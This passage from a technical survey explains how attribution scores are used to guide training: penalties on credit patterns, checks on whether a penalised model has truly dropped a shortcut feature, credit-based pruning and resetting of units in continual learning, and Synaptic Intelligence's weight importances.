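| Attribution penalty | 85.29 | 24.26 | 64.68 |
| Both combined | 82.35 | 47.06 | 66.33 |

Adversarial training produced most of the gain in overlap, though it doesn't compute any attributions. Chen and colleagues also note that a stable attribution isn't necessarily correct.

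### Penalties on patterns of credit

Marks and targets require someone to know which features matter. Erion and colleagues instead penalise patterns in the credits, which they compute with expected gradients. They tested three penalties:

- Smoothness: neighbouring pixels should get similar credit. The penalty adds up |φᵢ − φⱼ| over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, where φᵢ is the credit of pixel i.
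- Graph: related features should matter about equally. The penalty is Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where φ̄ᵢ is the average size of feature i's credit over many examples and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between features i and j.
- Sparsity: a few features should get most of the credit. With p features, the penalty is −Σᵢⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ), which is −2 times the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics.

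For four features, average credits of (1, 0, 0, 0) give a sparsity penalty of −1.5, and equal credits give 0. Multiplying all the credits by 10 changes neither value, so a network cannot lower this penalty just by shrinking its output.

They tested smoothness on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, training five networks with each method and adding random noise to the test images. At high noise levels on CIFAR-10, the penalised networks were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones, but their accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85. The researchers had chosen the penalty strength that made the attributions smoothest while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. When they allowed a loss of only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest. Smoothing plain gradients instead of expected gradients did not give the same robustness.

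The graph experiment used data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A network predicted how much of a drug would kill half of a patient's tumour cells from the drug and the patient's gene activity. The graph came from a database of gene interactions. The penalised network predicted significantly better than all the alternatives, including graph convolutional networks, which build the graph into the network itself.

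Two controls make this result more convincing. With a randomised graph, training with the penalty was no better than training without the penalty, so the gain came from the biological information and not just from evening out the credits. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not help significantly either. The penalised network's most important genes also belonged to more known biological pathways, but this is weaker evidence because a penalty that spreads credit among related genes makes such a result likely.

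For the sparsity experiment, Erion and colleagues used medical records of 13,000 patients to predict who would be alive ten years later. They trained each network on only 100 patients, tuned it on another 100, and repeated the experiment with 200 random samples. The sparsity penalty gave more accurate predictions than penalties on weights or gradients (p < 0.0001 in each comparison) and concentrated the credit on fewer features. Applying the same Gini penalty to gradients made networks sparser than the usual penalties on weights did, but not more accurate.

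### Where the guidance comes from

Marking relevant features by hand is slow, so some recent studies generate the marks automatically. In *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) did this for chatbot requests, such as booking a restaurant. Their program marks the main verb and the words that depend on it most directly. Language experts who saw only the marked words identified the type of request at least 96% of the time. Guiding models towards these words during training raised the agreement between attributions and marks by 3–4%. Training pushed the attributions towards the marks, so the higher agreement does not show that the models reasoned better.

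Automatic marks can also reduce accuracy. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues took masks from a general program that outlines objects in photographs and compared them with the networks' Grad-CAM maps, which combine a layer's activations with their gradients and use no reference. The paper describes the masks as helpful, but training with them gave lower accuracy than training without them on six of eight datasets.

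The ALIGN method trains a second network to draw the masks. This network learns to keep the parts of the image that make the classifier confident and to remove the rest. ALIGN raised accuracy on six of the eight datasets. But the masks show what the classifier uses, which may not be what it ought to use. If the classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the mask may keep the snow, and aligning the attributions with the mask would then reinforce the mistake.

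Experts may find it easier to rank features than to mark them in every example. In *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, Fouladi and Rahmani (2026) let an expert draw a graph showing which measurements in a time series should matter more than others. They apply Integrated Gradients to each measurement at each time step, turn the results into one score per measurement, and penalise pairs whose difference in score falls outside a chosen range.

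They treat the penalty and the task loss as separate objectives instead of adding them together. If the two gradients conflict, they remove from each the part that opposes the other, then average what is left. For example, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), what is left is (½, ½) and (0, 1), which average to (¼, ¾). A small step against this direction lowers both losses, while a small step against the plain sum of the gradients, (0, 1), would lower only the second.

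The score is highest when a measurement's credit accounts for the whole change in output since the reference. This is a flaw, because if the output has not changed, a measurement that the model ignores completely gets the highest score. Fouladi and Rahmani report that training satisfied over 80% of the expert's rankings and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, but they describe no experiments to support these figures.

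Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, asked whether explanations of hate-speech detection are equally good for posts about different groups. They trained their network to predict which words people had marked as evidence, rather than penalising its attributions, and used Integrated Gradients only afterwards, to measure how well the attributions agreed with those marks. They also trained an adversary, a part of the network that predicts the group from the internal activations, while training the rest of the network to make this prediction harder.

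| Training | Accuracy | Agreement with marks | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With marked words | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The marked words mainly improved agreement with people's marks, while the adversary narrowed the gap between groups the most. The differences are small, and the paper's figures are not entirely consistent, since another comparison gives the ordinary network's accuracy as 69.2%. Talukdar and colleagues caution that agreement with people's marks does not prove that an attribution reflects how the model decides.

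### Has the model dropped the feature or hidden it?

A low attribution score is weaker evidence that a network does not rely on a feature if the network was trained to lower that score. Training favours any change in the weights that lowers the loss, so the network may stop relying on the feature, or it may keep relying on it in a way that the score misses.

For example, some networks that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays have relied on tags that identify the hospital. Let t be 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not, and suppose that the network's output includes the term

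s(t) = 5·ReLU(t − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(t − 0.6)

This term is 0 without the tag and 1 with it, so the network relies on the tag. But the term rises only as the tag's input value goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Its slope is zero at 0 and 1, where the training examples lie, so a penalty on the gradient there would also be zero. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives the tag a credit of 1, so a penalty on that credit would detect the reliance. This supports Erion and colleagues' view that penalising gradients often fails to change how a model decides.

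Integrated Gradients can also miss a model's reliance on a feature. In the earlier example, where the model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the larger number gets no credit, even though resetting it to 0 would lower the output. A penalty on that credit would therefore be zero. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also rules out a general guarantee that credits reveal how a model responds to small changes.

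To test whether a penalty has worked, we therefore need a measurement that the penalty did not use. One option is to change the data so that the unwanted feature no longer helps. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. The gradient penalty fixed this. If the network had still relied on the squares in a way the penalty did not detect, its accuracy on the test images would have suffered.

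The same researchers also used ablation, which means removing features to see whether a model relies on them. They joined four measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Penalising the gradients for the flower measurements stopped the network from depending on them.

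A second attribution method is a less reliable check. Ross and colleagues used LIME, which changes the input in many ways and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. LIME revealed the reliance on grey squares, but in the other experiment it identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even though the ablation showed that the ordinary network depended on the flower features. If LIME had also failed to identify those features in a penalised network, that result on its own would have been weak evidence that the network ignored them.

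Liu and Avci checked their penalty by putting different group names into the same template sentences. For each name, they measured how far the rate of false alarms differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the same total for missed toxic comments fell from 3.51 to 0.11. These figures come from the network's actual predictions, so they are good evidence that it had stopped relying on those names. They don't cover names missing from the list, and the templates may reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

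The evidence for ALIGN is more mixed. Hong and colleagues trained networks on each of four collections of photographs and tested them on the other three, which gave 12 comparisons. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight and less accurate in four. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points and the largest loss was 7.6.

A stronger penalty can close some of the gaps that the objection describes. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that a gradient that is small at a training example may be large nearby. They therefore penalise the largest gradient for the marked features anywhere within a distance ε of the example, moving only those features:

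λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

Here m is 1 for marked features and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With ε = 0.5, the search around t = 1 in the hospital example would reach the steep part of the curve, where the slope is 5. With ε = 0.3, the search would find nothing because it would end before the steep part.

This maximum limits how much a real change to the marked features can affect the output, which a gradient at one point does not. If the slope is at most δ everywhere within distance ε, changing those features by up to ε changes the output by at most δε. Finding the exact maximum is too hard for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Random sampling and a gradient-based search may miss the maximum, but the third method computes an upper bound, so the guarantee still holds.

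Their method made about 20% fewer errors on test data than the best earlier methods, and it worked with marks on only 20% of the training examples. The quality of the marks mattered more than their number, which fits the experiments by Hong and colleagues, where poor masks did harm.

Even when a penalty stops a model from relying on one feature, the model can still use others that carry the same information. For instance, removing a patient's ethnicity from a model's attributions does not stop the model from using an address that predicts it. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested several kinds of penalty, including ordinary penalties on large weights, using artificial data for which the correct weights were known. It tracked an unwanted feature's estimated effect on the predictions throughout training. The penalties reduced this effect to near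 zero only when the feature was correlated with known concepts, and they often failed when it was closely correlated with unknown ones.

Checks, like attribution scores, can become less informative once developers tune a model against them. If developers adjust a penalty until an ablation test shows no reliance on a feature, they need a new test to know whether the reliance has gone. Liu and Avci avoided this problem by using the F1 score on ordinary comments to choose the strength of their penalty, which left the template sentences as an independent test.

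## Deciding which units to keep, reset or grow

An attribution penalty changes a network's weights but leaves all its units in place. Attributions can also help decide which units to keep. DeepLIFT's backward pass scores hidden units as well as inputs, and a unit that scores close to zero on every example is an obvious candidate for deletion. *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2020) uses these scores to prune trained networks, deleting parts of them to save memory and computation.

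One pruning method computes DeepLIFT scores on 512 training images, with a blurred copy of each image as its reference, and adds up each unit's absolute scores. It deletes the units with the lowest totals in each layer, trains the smaller network for another 30 passes through the data, and prunes again. In AlexNet, an image network from 2012, this removed about 97% of the weights and two-thirds of the arithmetic, but accuracy on photographs of 102 kinds of flowers fell from 81.9% to 69.8%. A variant that deletes single weights did better, removing 83% of the weights of a ResNet56 network with an error of 6.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the best earlier result of 6.92% with 85% removed.

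Retraining can repair much of the damage from a bad choice of units, so these figures are weak evidence about the scores. Sabih and colleagues therefore also deleted units without retraining. In a smaller network, accuracy fell less when they chose units by DeepLIFT score than by smallest weights.

The blurred reference affects which units the method deletes. A unit that detects large areas of colour responds almost equally to a photograph and its blurred copy, so it can get a score close to zero even if the network relies on it.

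### Resetting units while the network learns

Pruning a finished network means deciding what to remove once, or a few times, for a fixed task. When a network trains on one task after another, the useful units change, and the network often learns each new task less well than the earlier ones. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity, as distinct from forgetting, which is a drop in performance on old tasks.

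Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measured loss of plasticity on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring a network to distinguish two ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a purely linear network. Dead units seem to be part of the cause. A ReLU that outputs zero for every example also has a slope of zero, so training can no longer change its incoming weights. In a series of 800 tasks with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died.

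Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of resetting to ordinary training. After each example, the program does the following:

1. It updates all the weights with an ordinary gradient step.
2. It updates a running mean of each unit's activation.
3. It updates each unit's score, which estimates how useful the unit is.
4. Among the units older than, say, 100 updates, it picks a tiny share with the lowest scores. With a replacement rate of 0.0001 and 2,000 units in a layer, that is one unit every five examples.
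5. It gives these units new random incoming weights, sets their outgoing weights to zero, and restarts their age, running mean and score at zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't change the output. But it also contributes nothing yet, so the program would immediately reset it again without the age limit in step 4.

The main part of the score is the contribution utility, a running measure of how much a unit supplies to the units that read from it. For a unit with activation h and outgoing weights w₁, w₂, …, the update is

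z ← ηz + (1 − η) · |h − h̄| · Σₖ |wₖ|

where h̄ is the running mean of h and η, typically 0.99, controls the smoothing.

This is equivalent to applying DeepLIFT's Linear rule. The rule multiplies a weight by a difference-from-reference, so with h̄ as the reference activation, the unit contributes wₖ(h − h̄) to the sum inside unit k. The contribution utility adds up the absolute values of these contributions over all the units k and averages over time. Dohare and colleagues derived it from earlier work on pruning and don't mention DeepLIFT.

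The contribution utility resembles DeepLIFT only as far as the next layer. DeepLIFT would carry the contribution on to the output, whereas the contribution utility gives a unit full credit for feeding another unit that has no effect on the output. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest passing utility backwards from the loss.

They also divide the score by the total size of the unit's incoming weights, because small weights are easier to change, particularly with Adam, a common training algorithm that limits the size of each weight's step. Dividing by this total is a guess about the unit's future rather than a measure of credit. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output and the unit's contributions unchanged but divides the full score by 10. The full score therefore depends on how the network is implemented,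 as DeepLIFT's scores do for other reasons.

### A unit that always outputs 5

A unit that always outputs 5 and has a single outgoing weight of 2 shows the effect of the reference. Its contribution is 2 × 5 = 10 against a reference of zero, but 2 × (5 − 5) = 0 against its own mean. A program that uses zero would keep this unit, and one that uses the mean would reset it. The table adds two other units with the same outgoing weight.

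| Activation | Mean | Average score against zero | Average score against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 on half the examples, 6 on the rest | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 on one example in ten, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |

The unit in the last row responds to something rare. It is the first of the three to be discarded when the reference is zero, but nearly the safest when the reference is the mean.

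Each reference corresponds to a different way of removing the unit. If the program deletes the constant unit, the next unit's sum drops by 10. Adding 10 to the next unit's bias first prevents any change, because a bias is also a constant. Dohare and colleagues make this adjustment before a reset by adding h̄·wₖ to the bias of each unit k. The score against the mean is the average error that remains after the adjustment. For the unit that alternates between 4 and 6, the next layer receives a steady 10 instead of 8 or 12, so the error is 2 every time.

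Removing a constant unit is harmless only if its output would have stayed constant. A unit that detects clothing outputs zero throughout a long run of handwritten digits, so both references give it a score of 0, and a reset erases what it had learned. With η = 0.99, the running mean mostly reflects the last few hundred examples, so the score cannot show that the unit was useful before then.

Dohare and colleagues' preprint, first released in 2023 and revised in April 2024, contains the mean correction. The method also appears in their *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) cite the *Nature* paper and a first version of the method from 2021, and describe the score as a running average of activation weighted by outgoing connections, with no mean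 subtracted. Their one-sentence summary may simply omit the correction, but anyone who uses continual backpropagation should check which formula their code contains.

Dohare and colleagues compared several scores on a small regression problem and found that every part of the full score helped, including the mean correction. The network had only five hidden units, all using tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. A saturated tanh unit is an example of the constant unit in the table. In ReLU networks, units that stop responding usually output zero, where the two references agree, so the correction probably matters less.

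### Results on long sequences of tasks

Dohare and colleagues rearranged the pixels in a new random order for each of the 800 digit tasks, so that nothing learned about the old images carried over. Over 30 runs, continual backpropagation was the only method whose accuracy did not decline. It worked with a wide range of replacement rates and left almost no dead units. Adam, which many researchers use by default, lost plasticity much faster than plain gradient descent. On the pairs of ImageNet classes, continual backpropagation was more accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first.

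In the *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on 100 classes of small photographs, adding five classes at a time. By the end, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, and continual backpropagation closed this gap.

L2 regularization, a much simpler method that pulls every weight towards zero and scores no units, also did well. Networks trained with it kept improving over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, though continual backpropagation was better. When a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning in another experiment, continual backpropagation needed slight L2 regularization as well. Without it, the results depended heavily on the settings.

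### The Growth Path

Continual backpropagation keeps the number of units fixed and scores each unit only by its effect on the next layer. The Growth Path, which Jin and Li published in November 2026, changes the number of units and traces credit back from the outputs. Jin and Li call this credit a nutrient, after the growth factors that developing nerve cells compete for.

Every layer gets the same total credit, the budget B. With M outputs, each output starts with B/M. A unit j that holds credit σⱼ passes all of it to the units below, in proportion to how much it uses them. The use that j makes of unit i is

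uᵢⱼ = āᵢ · |Wᵢⱼ|

where āᵢ is the running mean of i's activation and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. Unit i therefore receives

nᵢ = Σⱼ σⱼ · uᵢⱼ / Σₖ uₖⱼ

where k runs over all the units in i's layer. It then passes on the same amount, so σᵢ = nᵢ. The shares that each unit hands out add up to 1, which is why the total in every layer stays at B.

Suppose an output has 3 credits to divide between two units. The first always outputs 5 and feeds a weight of 2, so its use is 10. The second has an activation that varies between examples, with a mean of 1, and feeds a weight of −5, so its use is 5. Because the implicit reference is zero, the first unit gets 2 credits and the second gets 1, even though a bias could replace the first. Subtracting the mean activation first, as in continual backpropagation, would give all 3 credits to the second unit. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation, so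 two units that always cancel each other's effect can both receive plenty of credit.

Every 100 updates, the program routes the credit and adds the result to a smoothed level for each unit. It then applies three rules:

- It deletes a unit whose level is below 0.05.
- It may split a unit whose level is above 1.5. At most about 1% of a layer's units can divide at one check, starting with the highest levels.
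- It exempts units younger than 3,750 updates from both rules, and trains their incoming weights with three times the usual step size.

In the main experiment, when a unit divides, the new unit's incoming weights are an equal blend of fresh random weights and a slightly altered copy of the parent's. The new unit takes a quarter of the parent's outgoing weights and a quarter of its level, and the parent keeps the rest. In other experiments, the new unit inherits nothing from the parent or is almost a copy of it.

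Independent evidence supports the exemption for young units. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) added units to an image network during training. The new units were about as active as the older ones from the start but received only a fraction of the gradient, so they learned slowly. A program that evaluated them early would delete them before they had time to learn.

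The fixed budget B controls the size of the network. The average credit in a layer of N units is B/N, so as a layer grows, more of its units fall below the deletion threshold, and as it shrinks, more rise above the division threshold. When Jin and Li removed the fixed total and let each unit's credit depend only on its own use, all 15 runs on one series of tasks grew until they reached the storage limit of 768 units per layer.

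### What the Growth Path gained and lost

In the main experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 300 units first learned 500 tasks drawn from five kinds of images. In the next 1,500 tasks, digits and letters were common, cursive Japanese characters appeared once in 20 tasks, and the other two kinds did not appear again. Jin and Li switched on the Growth Path at the start of this second phase. The table shows the results with Adam and with SGD, which is plain gradient descent on small batches. It gives computation as a share of the ordinary network's and differences in percentage points.

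| Training | Computation | Common images | Rare images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary network | 100% | 93.92% | 72.41% |
| Adam, budget 100 | 60% | +1.16 | +4.3 |
| Adam, budget 50 | 24% | +1.01 | +0.8 |
| Adam, budget 25 | 12% | +0.54 | −3.5 |
| SGD, ordinary network | 100% | 96.15% | 87.84% |
| SGD, budget 100 | 77% | +0.31 | −1.5 |
| SGD, budget 50 | 31% | −0.05 | −5.0 |
| SGD, budget 25 | 15% | −0.85 | −11.7 |

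The method made the network smaller and more accurate on the common images when used with Adam, but with SGD it saved computation and reduced accuracy on the rare images. The Adam baseline was also weak, and even the best of these Adam networks, at about 95.1%, was less accurate than the ordinary network with SGD. Late in the second phase, over 90% of the units in two of the ordinary Adam network's three layers were inactive, compared with 60% and 35% for SGD. Jin and Li suggest that their method mainly corrects waste that Adam causes, but they have not tested this explanation.

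To test whether the credit scores mattered, they repeated each run with the same number of deletions and divisions at the same times, but chose the units at random. With Adam, random choice eliminated the whole gain. The Growth Path was 1.30 points better than random choice with a budget of 100 and 1.04 points better with 50. With SGD, its advantage was only 0.02 and 0.27 points at the same budgets. In another experiment with Adam, where the network started small and old kinds of image kept returning, using the scores was just 0.15 points better than random choice when new units inherited half their weights, and 0.53 points better when they were near-copies.

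Jin and Li also checked the scores against ablation by silencing one unit at a time and recording how much the loss rose, this time in networks trained on digits with rearranged pixels. The rank correlation between this rise and the unit's credit level was 0.43 to 0.54 in the three layers when new units inherited nothing, and 0.30 to 0.42 when they inherited half their weights. The scores were more reliable at the extremes. Removing the quarter of first-layer units with the most credit lowered accuracy by 21.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a random quarter. Removing the quarter with the least credit lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 points in any layer.

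Correlations of this size allow many mistakes. Before the second phase of the main experiment, Jin and Li used ablation to record which kind of image each unit served. In the first 100 tasks of that phase, with Adam and a budget of 100, the method removed 98% of the units that served no purpose and 67% of those for images that never came back. But it also removed 44% of the units for the common images, and that share reached about 70% by the end. The network kept its accuracy, presumably because new units inherit weights from units with high credit.

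A variant of the method stores low-credit units from the original network instead of deleting them, and brings a unit back when it would receive at least its layer's average credit. Compared with deletion, accuracy on the rare images was 3.8 points higher with Adam at a budget of 100 and 4.6 points higher at a budget of 50. With SGD, the gains were 1.2 and 2.2 points. The stored units returned mostly during tasks with the rare images, although the program has no information about which task is running. They often returned only briefly, and 36% to 58% of them were below the deletion threshold again when their exemption ended.

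When networks started from scratch on 800 tasks with rearranged pixels, the Growth Path raised accuracy with Adam from 94.0% to 95.2%, while ordinary networks of similar size fell to about 91%. With SGD, it began 2.1 points behind the larger ordinary network and finished 2.3 points ahead. In the experiment where old images kept returning, it beat ordinary networks with Adam but at best tied them with SGD.

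All of these results come from small networks trained on tiny grayscale images, with five runs per comparison. Jin and Li compared the method only with ordinary networks and the random controls, not with continual backpropagation or any other method that resets or grows units, so it is not yet known whether routing credit from the outputs works better than the simpler scores.

### Scores based on activity and loss

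In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score a unit by its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer. Their method, ReDo, periodically resets units that score at or below a threshold, usually 0.1. The score measures activations relative to zero and doesn't include outgoing weights, so ReDo would keep the unit that always outputs 5 even if no other unit used it.

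"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that the share of dormant units grew as programs learned to play Atari games. Shuffling the labels of an image dataset during training had the same effect, which suggests that changing targets are a cause. Programs played as well as before when units that had stopped responding completely were deleted. This supports using a score of zero to identify units that can be removed, but it is not evidence about units with low, nonzero activity. On 17 games, ReDo, which resets dormant units, prevented the collapse in performance that otherwise occurred when a program made many updates per step of play.

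The loss offers a more direct measure. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, define the utility of a weight w as the rise in the loss L when w becomes zero. Measuring this exactly takes one more run of the network per weight, so they estimate it:

utility ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w + ½w² · ∂²L/∂w²

The first term is the negative of gradient × input, with a weight in place of the input, and it has the same weakness: it can be 0 for a weight that matters. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and training has reached w = 3. The slope is 0, so the first term is 0, but setting w to zero would raise the loss by 9. The second term adds the missing 9. In a small network, the estimate with both terms ranked the weights in the order closest to that of their true utilities throughout training, while the first term alone became less accurate once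 learning levelled off.

A loss-based score still depends on the reference. Setting the constant unit's weight of 2 to zero removes 10 from the next sum, which will usually raise the loss, so the weight looks important even though a bias could add the same 10. Elsayed and Mahmood's method, UPGD, adds noise to low-utility weights and makes smaller changes to high-utility ones, without deleting any, so a wrong utility estimate does less damage than a wrong deletion would.

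### Partial resets

McCutcheon and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, argue that full resets are too abrupt for reinforcement learning, where a sudden change in behaviour also changes the data that the program learns from next. Their method, calibrated partial resets (CPR), pulls each unit part of the way back towards a random starting state. The unit's score u is the size of the loss gradient with respect to its incoming weights, smoothed over time and divided by the layer's average. The strength of the pull is

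r = ρ · min(2 / (1 + e^(κ(u − 1))), 1)

and the program then replaces each incoming weight w with (1 − r)w plus r times a new random weight, and multiplies each outgoing weight by 1 − r. With the usual settings, ρ = 0.015 and κ = 16, a unit with an average or lower score moves 1.5% of the way. A unit 10% above average moves 0.5% of the way, and one 20% above average about 0.1%.

This score measures how strongly the current errors push on a unit, so a useful unit that has finished learning can score low. A pull of 1.5% does such a unit little harm, since training can correct it before the next pull. The score has no reference and isn't an attribution.

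McCutcheon and colleagues tested CPR on a simulated ant for 400 million steps, changing the floor's friction every 20 million. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for 4 million steps. CPR was the only method with no collapse in 15 runs. With a threshold of 4,000, it still had none, while Adam and every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and a gradient-based reset method called ReGraMa also had no collapses, but a run has to reach a high reward before it can fall that far.

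The table shows the final scores in two other experiments, with five runs each. "No resets" is the training algorithm that the reset methods build on, which is Muon for the robot arm and Adam for the games.

| Method | Robot-arm tasks | Simplified Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.200 | 52.3 |
| ReGraMa | 0.155 | 15.0 |
| ReDo | 0.137 | 11.5 |
| Continual backpropagation | 0.100 | 5.8 |
| No resets | 0.145 | 1.9 |

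On the robot-arm tasks, ReDo and continual backpropagation scored lower than the algorithm without resets. CPR's lead on the games is large but uncertain, because its scores varied widely between runs.

On the ant task, continual backpropagation kept the share of dormant units almost as steady as CPR did, but some of its runs still collapsed, so preventing dormancy was not enough to keep training stable. McCutcheon and colleagues attribute the difference in stability to the size of each reset, and CPR's gradients did fluctuate less. But the two methods also score units differently, so comparing them cannot show whether the difference comes from which units are reset or from how much each one is changed.

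## Crediting individual weights along the training path

A network can forget a task even if it keeps all its units, because training on the next task overwrites its weights. One remedy is to find the weights that mattered most for the old task and keep them nearly fixed. The gradient at the end of training identifies these weights poorly, because by then it is close to zero for most weights, even those whose changes greatly lowered the loss. Adding up gradients along a path solves this problem for weights, as it does for inputs whose effect has saturated.

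The function is now the loss L, its inputs are the weights θ₁, …, θₙ, and the reference is the set of weights at the start of training. The path is the one that training actually took. If θ(t) stands for the weights at time t, the chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes:

dL/dt = Σₖ ∂L/∂θₖ · dθₖ/dt

Integrating both sides from the start of training to its end at time T gives, as in the completeness proof for Integrated Gradients,

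L(θ(T)) − L(θ(0)) = Σₖ ∫₀ᵀ ∂L/∂θₖ · dθₖ/dt dt

Each term on the right is one weight's share of the change in loss. A negative share means the weight's movements lowered the loss.

This path has an advantage over the line from a black image to a photograph because every point on it is a network that existed during training, and training already computes gradients along it. But the path isn't straight, so symmetry is not guaranteed. As with the product of two inputs, the credit can depend on which weight moves first, so two training runs with the same start and end can give different credits. A weight can even get credit when it ends at its starting value, whereas Integrated Gradients never gives credit to an unchanged input.

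### Synaptic Intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, used these shares to protect weights. Their method, Synaptic Intelligence (SI), works as follows:

1. At the start of a task, the program stores the weights and sets a running sum ωₖ to zero for each one.
2. At every update, it multiplies the slope of the loss for weight k by the change in that weight, and subtracts the product from ωₖ. The sum therefore grows when the weight's movement lowers the loss.
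3. At the end of the task, it divides ωₖ by the squared distance Δₖ² between the weight's first and last values, plus a small constant ξ. It adds the result to the weight's importance Ωₖ, which accumulates over tasks.
4. On the next task, it adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their values θ̃ₖ at the end of the previous task.

The loss for the new task is then

L_new + c · Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

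where c sets the strength of the protection.

The division in step 3 turns credit for past progress into an estimate of how much changing a weight later would raise the old loss. Suppose the old loss is 4(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)² and both weights start at 0. Training lowers the loss from 8 to 0, and each weight gets a credit of 4. But w₁ moved by 1 and w₂ by 2, so, ignoring ξ, their importances are 4/1² = 4 and 4/2² = 1. With c = 1, the penalty is 4(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)², which equals the old loss, so the program can avoid raising that loss without the old data. In a real network the match is approximate, because the effect of one weight depends on the others. The constant ξ keeps the importance from becoming extremely large when a weight ends close to where it started.

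Keeping the running sum takes little extra compute because training already computes both factors, the slope and the change in the weight. Zenke and Laborieux (2024) point out in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* that the calculation is even simpler under plain gradient descent. Each change is the slope times a fixed negative step size, so the running sum is a constant times the sum of squared slopes. They also note that the method requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins, which is a drawback.

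The original experiments used small image networks. In the first, a network learned to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five pairs of digits. By the end, accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance without the penalty, but only slightly with it. On ten tasks with rearranged pixels, SI did about as well as elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After each task, EWC computes each weight's importance from its Fisher information, which is the average squared slope, with respect to that weight, of the log probability of a label drawn from the network's predictions. On six tasks with small photographs, SI gave higher accuracy than training without the penalty on every task except the last.

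### What the running sum really measures

SI's running sum should use the slope of the loss on all the training data. In practice, it multiplies the slope on the current small batch by the weight change, which that same slope determined, so the same noise enters both factors. Let the batch slope be g + σ, where g is the slope on all the data and σ is noise that averages zero. With step size η, the weight changes by −η(g + σ), and the running sum grows by η(g + σ)². On average, this growth is ηg² plus η times the variance of the noise.

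For example, suppose g is 0, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and η is 0.01. After 1,000 updates the running sum is 10, although the correct products average zero.

Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflates the scores. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that the part due to noise was five to six times as large as the rest, and tested which part protects the network. One version of SI computed the slope on a second, independent batch to remove the bias. Another multiplied each update by the difference between the slopes on the two batches to leave only the noise. The table shows average accuracy (%) over all tasks.

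| Importance score | Digits with rearranged pixels | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI without the bias | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| SI with only the bias | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| EWC | 97.1 | 73.1 |

SI performed worse without the bias, but keeping only the bias did no harm. This is because the amount of noise is informative. If a weight's slope varies widely from batch to batch, the predictions for some examples are sensitive to that weight. Benzing shows that when the network trains with Adam, as in the original experiments, SI's score is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information that EWC uses.

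If this account is right, larger batches should make SI worse because they have less noise. The path integral explanation does not predict this. With 2,048 examples per batch, SI's accuracy on the photographs fell to 70.0%, while Benzing's score, designed to measure the squared slopes directly, reached 74.4%. SI's success is therefore poor evidence that dividing up the fall in loss identifies the weights worth protecting.

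### A hundred tasks in a language model

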